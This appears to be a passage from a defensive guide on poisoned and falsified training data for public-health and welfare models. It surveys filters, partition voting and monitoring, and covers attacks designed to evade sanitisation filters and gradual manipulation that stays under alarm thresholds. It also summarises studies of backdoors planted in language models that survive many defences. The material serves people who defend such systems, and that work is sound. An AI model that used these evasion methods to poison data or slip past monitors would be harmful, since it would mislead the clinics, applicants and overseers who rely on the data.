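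Refitting a large model to measure each record's influence would take too long, so programs estimate it instead. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies a filter based on such estimates to models that summarise text, with 10% of the training data false. The filter found 90.4% of the false records in ordinary attacks and 73.8% when the attackers had planned for it.

### Spectral signatures

A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, its internal features, before choosing a label. Tran, Li and Mądry found in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that false records can stand out in these features even when they look normal in the original data. They use the features to look for records that plant a backdoor.

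The builder first trains a network on all the data. Among the records with each label, she subtracts the average features from each record's features and finds the direction in which the records vary most. A record's score is the square of its position along that direction. She then removes the records with the highest scores and retrains the network.

Suppose a label has ten records with two features each. Two genuine records lie at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two false ones lie at (6, 6). The average is (1.2, 1.2), and the records vary most along the diagonal. Each false record scores about 46, and no genuine record scores more than 6. The method removes one and a half times as many records as the builder thinks could be false. If she expects at most two, it removes both false records and one genuine one.

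Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when the squared distance between the average genuine record and the average false one is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *ε* is the share of records that are false and *σ* is an upper limit on each group's standard deviation in any direction. For the proof to apply, the averages must be at least about 11*σ* apart if 5% of records are false, and about 35*σ* apart if 0.5% are. The method may still work at smaller distances.

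On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the filter removed many and often all of the false records, and retraining nearly eliminated the backdoor. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on false images that were closer to genuine ones. Of 800 images, 100 were false. The filter flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of those were false.

Bogus respondents may be even harder to find this way, since each can be wrong in a different direction. A minority of genuine records can also account for the main direction of variation. For example, if a few posts labelled "ill" are in Spanish and the rest are in English, the filter may remove the Spanish ones.

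### A test on posts about metapneumovirus

In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) tested a spectral filter on 50,285 records drawn from posts about human metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. Their design gives a language model five labelled posts and asks it to label another as positive, negative or neutral. They altered the example posts, for instance by swapping in synonyms or inserting "not". They report that this flipped 67% of the labels, and that accuracy after filtering was 46.67%.

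The experiment doesn't support claims about either the damage or the filter. The paper says that "a placeholder function was used to simulate predictions", and the results look like guesses. Two random guesses among three labels differ two-thirds of the time, so guessing alone would produce a flip rate of about 67%. Accuracy was 33.4% with the original examples, about what guessing would give, and rose to 36.9% with the altered ones.

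The filter flagged 874 records whether the researchers had altered a quarter of the examples or all of them. When they had altered all of them, the filter passed roughly 49,400 altered records as clean. Accuracy after filtering was the same in every case. When a post had no label, the researchers used the model's prediction as the correct answer, which makes the accuracy hard to interpret.

There is better evidence that altered examples can mislead language models. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, 2025) reports that such examples significantly worsened performance in experiments that included GPT-4. But a health department that uses only five fixed examples doesn't need a statistical filter, because somebody can read all five and check their labels.

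### Voting among separately trained models

In partition voting, described in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the builder splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each and takes the models' most common answer. A false record affects only the model trained on the part that contains it, and the builder doesn't need to identify any false records.

Suppose 51 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, decide by majority vote whether a household needs support, and the vote is 35 yes to 16 no. Altering nine parts can switch at most nine votes, so yes would still win by 26 to 25. Altering a tenth part could reverse the decision. In general, the answer cannot change if the number of altered parts is at most half the gap in votes between the top two answers, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

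The guarantee holds no matter how cleverly someone chooses the false records, but it applies to one prediction at a time. If the vote for a household is 27 to 24, the prediction is safe against only one altered part. A guaranteed prediction can also still be wrong, since all 51 models could share the same mistake.

#### Why the split should be by account

Levine and Feizi assign each record to a part with a hash, a fixed calculation on the record itself. If one person writes 200 false records from one account, the hash spreads them over about 50 of the 51 parts, so a guarantee that tolerates nine corrupted parts gives no protection. If the builder calculates the hash from the account name instead, all 200 records go into the same part. They then affect only that part, however many there are, and changing a record's content doesn't move it to another part.

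This adaptation protects the example against any nine accounts. Someone with 12 accounts would reach about 11 parts on average, which could change the result. Keeping suspected clusters in the same part helps, but it weakens the formal guarantee because a new false account could link two genuine clusters and move many honest records to another part. For benefit forms, the builder could split the data by municipality or interviewer, since one official may have altered thousands of households' answers.

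#### What the guarantee costs

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10, the combined vote of Levine and Feizi's 50 models classified about 70.2% of test images correctly, while Tran and colleagues' ordinary network reached 92–93%. The networks differed, so splitting the data may not explain the whole gap. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and adding or deleting up to nine training records could not have changed it. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee shrank to five records, because the weaker models' votes were more divided.

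Splitting the training data among many models reduces accuracy less on simpler tasks. On handwritten digits, 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy, and the corresponding guarantee covered 448 records. But a small project has too little data to split this way. Cincinnati's researchers labelled about 1,370 posts by hand, and dividing those among 51 models would give each about 27.

Accuracy falls much less when outsiders can alter only the labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the records and use only the labels from its own part. Fifty models trained this way reached 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee covered 25 changed labels. This method could suit a department that collects genuine posts but pays strangers to label them.

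Partition voting may be hard to improve on by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the strongest possible protection, provided each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible.

### False records designed to pass a filter

Filters can look effective in tests because the false records in those tests were not designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed false records to evade filters and added 3% to two text datasets. They then applied five filters, including ones based on error, distance to similar records and directions of variation. Existing attacks that did not account for the filters failed, but the new records raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a sentiment classifier's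 from 12% to 29%.

A filter that looks for isolated records will miss false records that resemble each other, and a filter based on error can fail as it did in the clinic example. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the training procedure and the test records, which is more than most real falsifiers would have.

#### Regression results from 2026

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in models that predict numbers. The researchers used data on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use to test TRIM, the Huber method and SEVER, which removes records that pull the fit in an unusual direction. When the false records were hardest to detect, most of these defences gave worse predictions than using no defence. Some also failed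 against more conspicuous records once more than about 15% of the data was false.

A defence can make a model worse by removing genuine records and leaving false ones in. However, the least conspicuous false records did less damage to an undefended model, so where a defence increased the error, the error may have been small to begin with. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the type of model, but not which defence the builder would use.

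Methods like TRIM and SEVER also need the share of false records in advance. If 20% of records are false and the filter removes 5% of the data, about 15.8% of what remains is false even if every removal is correct. *TraceGuard* (2026) therefore argues for choosing the removal rate separately for each dataset.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which rejects records outside a band around the model's predictions. The band widens when the data are harder to fit, so the builder doesn't have to guess how many records are false. BayesClean did better than most other methods when more than 20% to 30% of the records were false. DUTI, an older method that uses a small set of trusted records, also did well except on house prices.

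#### Other recent tests

Defences have also performed poorly outside regression. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 false examples with 5,040 genuine ones in a language model's training data. Most of the filters it tested found none of the false examples, and the best missed more than half. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences on malware detectors and found only limited protection. One of the six, partition voting with five models, can guarantee an answer only if at most two parts are altered, so its failure doesn't contradict the theorem.

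*TED-LaST* (2025) reports that over 90% of the records its detector flagged were false, even in attacks designed to avoid detection. But the researchers already had these attacks, and a later one could target the new detector. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe planted data for language models that survived 11 defences, and recommend auditing the trained model as well as the data.

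These results matter most where someone has a strong reason to defeat the filter, as Colombia's local officials did. A bogus respondent who wants to earn a dollar won't study the model's internal features, so an ordinary filter may still work well on opt-in survey data. Builders should test a filter against the kind of falsifier they expect.

### Comparing records with a few checked examples

A few checked records can improve a filter more than another assumption about what false records look like. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a small set of examples known to be genuine or false. Their program compares each unchecked record with all the examples and uses their labels to predict whether it is genuine or false, giving the most similar examples the most weight.

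In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 false images and no trigger, the program found at least 480 of them and removed less than 2% of the training data. Having genuine examples from every category mattered more than having many of them. These results come from images, so the program would need separate tests on posts and survey answers.

Inspecting a record may not be enough to tell whether it is false. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional inspectors missed over 86% of subtly altered images. In the same study, one false image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than guessing. A model builder should therefore check records against outside evidence, such as an independent visit to a household. A welfare office that audits applicants already finds both false and confirmed answers, and it should save both.

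### Honest people who look like outliers

Rare but genuine records can also have large errors and unusual features. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs of celebrities, in which blond men were the smallest group. With a filter that removes isolated records, the model was right about 40.5% of the time on its worst group. When the researchers stopped the filter from removing members of the smallest group, the figure was 54.8%. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so the harm could not be detected from that measure.

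The planted backdoor worked less than 1% of the time in either case, so removing the genuine minority added almost no protection. A welfare office could similarly exempt small groups from automatic removal, but falsifiers may claim to belong to those groups. Independently confirming membership before exempting a record would reduce that risk.

Training methods that help minority groups can also help an attacker. Some give extra weight to records the model gets wrong, because many of these come from small groups. In the celebrity data, one such method raised the attack's success rate to 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues kept the false records from receiving extra weight. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the model is likely to make larger errors on some false records than on any genuine group.

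Filters built for other purposes can have the same problem. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that a filter built to protect privacy removed minority records more often in a test with coloured digits.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods. The accuracy costs are only a rough guide, because several come from tests on images.

| Method | Assumption | Cost in accuracy | How it fails | Risk to genuine minorities |
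|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight caps | One person can't easily control many accounts | Usually small | The builder doesn't know which accounts belong together | Close communities may look like one cluster |
| Medians and trimming | The builder has an upper limit on the false share | Small for symmetric data, larger for skewed data | Many slightly false values lean the same way | Trimming drops extreme but genuine cases, such as the sickest patients |
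| Removal by error or influence | False records stand out from the fit | Sometimes worse than no defence | False records hide one another | High, because rare records also fit badly |
| Spectral signatures | False records share a strong direction, and the builder can limit their number | Small in the original image tests | False and genuine records have similar features | High if a minority accounts for the main direction |
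| Partition voting | One person can reach only a few parts | Often large | Somebody controls accounts in many parts | Each part may contain too few minority records to learn from |
| Comparison with checked examples | The checks are correct and cover every group | Small in image tests | A check is wrong, or a new kind of false record appears | High if the checked examples leave a group out |

A clinic that forecasts from public posts should probably start with account caps. It can then use its own visit records from past seasons to compare how well trimming and influence-based removal predict. A welfare office has fewer reliable labels, so it may gain more from audits and from limits on each interviewer's influence. Partition voting makes most sense when the office has many records, the decision has few possible answers, and a guarantee is worth some loss of accuracy. Before using it, the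 office should check how well the combined models work for its smallest groups.

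## Testing, monitoring and repairing a model in use

Screening and careful training still leave an unknown number of false records in the data. Before builders let a model affect patients or applicants, they can measure how much such records would change its decisions. Once the model is running, they need to detect new falsification and be able to undo its effects.

### An acceptance test

The builder should start by comparing the model's predictions with trusted reference data, overall and for each group that could be harmed. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that poisoning meant to ruin a whole model usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, but that targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. An overall score can miss targeted poisoning, as standard benchmarks did with the poisoned medical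 language models.

The reference data must include enough households from each group. If a model is right about 70% of a minority group, checking 40 households gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and checking 200 gives about 6. When the group makes up 4% of applicants, a random sample would need 5,000 households to include 200 from the group, so a welfare office should sample that group separately. It should also visit the homes, because Indonesian households hid televisions even in a survey that couldn't affect their benefits.

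Checking a model by group can involve handling sensitive data such as ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, lets more organisations use such data to find and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data wouldn't work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

The next step is to retrain the model without each source in turn. Suppose a clinic network forecasts visits from public posts, pharmacy sales and its own past visits, and tests four versions on 180 past nights.

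| Sources used | Typical error, whole city | Typical error, smallest district | Nights on which the staffing decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 9% | 21% | |
| Without posts | 10% | 12% | 31 |
| Without pharmacy sales | 12% | 22% | 24 |
| Without past visits | 15% | 26% | 40 |

Using social-media posts slightly improves the forecast for the whole city but makes the forecast for the smallest district much worse. The cause might be false posts or the small number of people there who post about being ill. In either case, the network should leave posts out of that district's forecast. The small improvement for the whole city doesn't prove that the posts are genuine, because false records can offset another error, as they did in Pew's 2024 election survey.

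Finally, the builder adds simulated false records to a copy of the data and notes when a decision changes. The simplified clinic model predicts 60 visits plus 2 per post, and the clinic calls an extra nurse when the forecast reaches 100.

| Genuine posts tonight | Forecast without false posts | False posts that would bring in a nurse | Contaminated share at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 50% |
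| 16 | 92 | 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 98 | 1 | 5% |

It takes much more falsified data to make the model give a wrong result on a quiet night than near the cut-off. A single figure for how much contamination the model can tolerate would hide this difference.

She should do the same with the training data, using several patterns of falsification. In the earlier welfare example, 280 of 400 minority households needed support. If somebody reverses labels at random, the model keeps approving the group until half of all labels are false, so a test that used only random errors would make the model look very safe. But if somebody changes only the labels of minority households that need support, the model stops approving the group after 81 changes, or 0.8% of the 10,000 labels.

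### When a manipulable source is worth using

Suppose that using posts saves a clinic 8 units of cost in a normal week, through better staffing, and costs it 200 in a week when somebody floods the forecast with false posts. If attacks occur in a fraction *p* of weeks, the average gain per week is

8 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 8/208, or about 3.8%, which is two weeks a year.

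The clinic is unlikely to know the attack rate that precisely. Even if the true rate were 5.6%, it would have a 5% chance of going 52 weeks without an attack. It would need 77 weeks without one to rule out rates above 3.8% with 95% confidence. If it had one attack in a year, the observed rate would be 1.9%, but the true rate could be as high as 8.8%.

These calculations assume that the clinic notices every attack and that attacks are independent. Real attacks may come in clusters, and past attacks are a poor guide to future ones if people's reasons to attack change. For example, a forecast that nobody knew about last year might attract pranksters after a newspaper writes about it.

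When the rate is uncertain, the clinic should average the rates it considers possible, weighting each by its probability. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the rate is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The average is 4.8%, so the clinic should leave posts out, even though the most likely rate is well below the limit.

The rule also adds up gains and losses that may fall on different people. If the clinic saves money in normal weeks but patients wait for hours in weeks with an attack, a small average gain is a weak reason to use posts. The NIST taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the setting.

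### Watching each source

A builder can set an alarm that compares each source's new data with its own recent past. Each source should have a separate alarm, because a jump in posts may barely change a forecast that also uses pharmacy sales and past visits. Staff would soon ignore the alarms if there were too many. Checking ten sources every day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, would produce about 36 false alarms a year.

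She can also train separate models on different sources and compare their forecasts. If the model that uses posts predicts 130 visits and the one that uses pharmacy sales predicts 85, some posts may be falsified, or there may be a real outbreak. In the Cincinnati study, posts tended to rise 11 days before visits did, so the forecast based on posts should rise first when illness spreads. When the forecasts disagree, it is therefore worth phoning a few doctors before discarding the posts.

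Delaying retraining gives the builder time to find false records before the model learns from them. The model can still use tonight's posts for tonight's forecast, but she waits perhaps six weeks before adding them to the training data. By then she has the visit records for the same nights, and someone may have reported a campaign of false posts. However, the delay also makes the model slower to adapt to real changes, such as people moving to a new platform.

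The clinic also needs a fallback model that never uses the suspect source. The version tested without posts in the acceptance test would work, provided the clinic runs it every day so that staff know it still works. A person should approve the switch to the fallback, because somebody who wanted the clinic to miss a real outbreak could post crude fakes to trigger it.

Monitoring can make a risky source worth using. Suppose the clinic catches half of the attacked weeks in time to switch to the fallback, and switches unnecessarily in 5% of normal weeks. The average cost of an attacked week falls from 200 to 100, and the average saving in a normal week falls from 8 to 7.6. Posts are then worth using if attacks occur in fewer than about 7.1% of weeks.

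### Manipulation too slow to set off an alarm

An alarm that compares each week's posts with a recent average can miss false posts that are added gradually, because they raise the average too. Suppose the alarm goes off when a week's posts exceed the average of the previous four weeks by 50%. There are 10 genuine posts a night, and somebody adds enough false ones to raise the total by 10% every week. Each week's count is at most about 26% above the recent average, so the alarm never goes off. By the eighth week there are about 21 posts a night, and the clinic is calling in a nurse it doesn't need.

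Adding up the forecast errors works better. If 80 patients come each night, the forecast is 2 visits too high in the first week, then 4.2, 6.6 and 9.3 in the next three. The total passes 20 in the fourth week, a month before the staffing decision changes. In practice, chance errors also add up, so the builder should use past seasons to choose a limit that the total rarely reaches in ordinary weeks. An alarm also doesn't show whether the cause is falsification or a real change, such as a platform gaining users.

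This check should use a frozen copy of the model. A model that retrains every week would learn to give posts less weight, so its errors would stay small while it became less able to detect a real outbreak. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these systems on recent data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant, and an attacker can use the retraining to make corrupted sensor readings seem normal.

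A welfare office has a harder problem because it rarely learns what applicants really earn. Applicants may learn over several years which answers help them qualify, so false answers may increase too gradually for any single month to look strange. Visiting randomly chosen applicants at home every month, and asking the same questions each time, would show whether the share of false answers is growing.

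### Evidence and proposals for hospitals

Abtahi and colleagues suggest ways to monitor medical AI, but their evidence is about attacks. They ran no attacks themselves and relied on earlier studies, mostly laboratory tests on standard collections of images or text. The success rates of 60% or more apply only to cases that contained an attacker's trigger, not to all patients. They rate their confidence as medium in five of their eight hypothetical scenarios and low in the other three. None of this provides the attack rate needed to apply the break-even rule.

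They also propose comparing a hospital's current model with its two previous versions, as part of their untested plan to compare different companies' models. They suggest that medical practice has probably changed if the current models agree with each other but differ from the older versions. If one company's model differs from all the others, it may be compromised. The first inference would be wrong if every current model had learned from the same falsified records, so a hospital should also check some of the cases against later diagnoses.

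They recommend looking for patterns of disagreement instead of investigating every case, since even expert radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases. Suppose a hospital's models normally disagree on 4% of its 1,000 daily cases, and an attack adds five disagreements, all in a group of 50 patients. The daily total rises from 40 to 45, which is within normal variation, but the group's count rises from 2 to 7. If the hospital watches 20 such groups, one of them will reach 7 by chance about every two weeks. The hospital therefore has reason to keep watching a group after one spike and to investigate if the spikes recur.

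Abtahi and colleagues also favour models whose intermediate steps people can check. One orthodontic system turns a video of a smile into 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements, so an anatomically impossible result would be obvious, but a false result within the normal range would not be.

Privacy law complicates monitoring because finding coordinated false records can require comparing many patients' files. According to the paper, this is a practical hurdle that hospitals can overcome with formal security procedures and a documented legal basis. The paper also warns that building a model in-house does not protect against false records, since staff can add them to a hospital's own training data.

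### Repairing the model and its decisions

Hershkovitz advises government agencies to assume that some data poisoning will occur and to plan how to work when they lose confidence in their data. He also recommends exercises that test how staff behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. A clinic could rehearse by giving its managers an altered forecast and seeing whether anyone questions it.

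Repair starts with tracing the false records to their origin, which requires storing each record with its source, its arrival date, the account or interviewer behind it, and a list of the model versions trained on it. After finding one false record, the builder should examine everything else from the same origin. The NIST taxonomy also recommends protecting cleaned data against later tampering. One way is to store a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, recalculating the checksum will almost certainly produce a different code.

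The builder then restores a model from before the false records arrived. Suppose a welfare office retrains on the first of each month and discovers in June that an interviewer has been inventing households since mid-February. The February model is the newest one trained before then. But the interviewer may have started earlier, and prices may have risen since February, so the old model should pass the acceptance test before the office relies on it. Meanwhile the builder removes the suspect records, retrains and runs the same test on the new version.

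Correcting a model doesn't help people it has already refused, so the office should run every application since March through the repaired model. Suppose 120 of 5,000 decisions change from refusal to approval and 60 change from approval to refusal. The office should start with the 120 people who were refused, contact them directly and pay them what they missed. If some of the other 60 answered truthfully, making them repay the money would punish them for somebody else's fraud.

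A person should review these cases, because the repaired model also makes mistakes. An automated appeal line like the one in Kenya could repeat the original error. The office should also invite other refused applicants to ask for a review, since both versions may have wrongly refused some of them.

All this requires a log of each person's answers, score, model version and decision. Abtahi and colleagues roughly estimate that poisoning takes 6 to 12 months to notice, which suggests keeping the logs for at least that long. A hospital that deleted them after 90 days might be able to repair its model but not find the patients the model had harmed.

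### EU rules and the NIST taxonomy

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the part of the AI Act on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and to perform consistently throughout their life. Their security must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate training data. Under the article, backup plans are one way to make a system robust. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs.

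The article names data poisoning but prescribes no test for it. Abtahi and colleagues make a similar complaint about EU rules for medical devices. It is also unclear how well the wording fits some of the falsification in welfare scoring. The security duties concern "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, whereas an applicant who hides a fan is using the form she was given. The general accuracy duty may matter more in her case.

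These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review places medical devices in the product group. Annex III covers decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits, so a welfare office's model would probably belong there if it counts as an AI system. A forecast used only to staff a clinic probably falls into neither group.

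Systems already on the market before these dates generally do not have to meet the new duties until their design changes significantly. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. A builder who waits for it would have little time to collect a baseline, which for a flu forecast requires at least one full winter of ordinary data.

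The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and available now. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and lists defences for each kind with their known weaknesses. The taxonomy can help a builder choose which false records to simulate in her acceptance test. For instance, she can test what an applicant who has seen only the form could falsify, and then what an official who has the formula could. The taxonomy deals with deliberate attacks, so she would have to add careless and mischievous respondents to the test herself.
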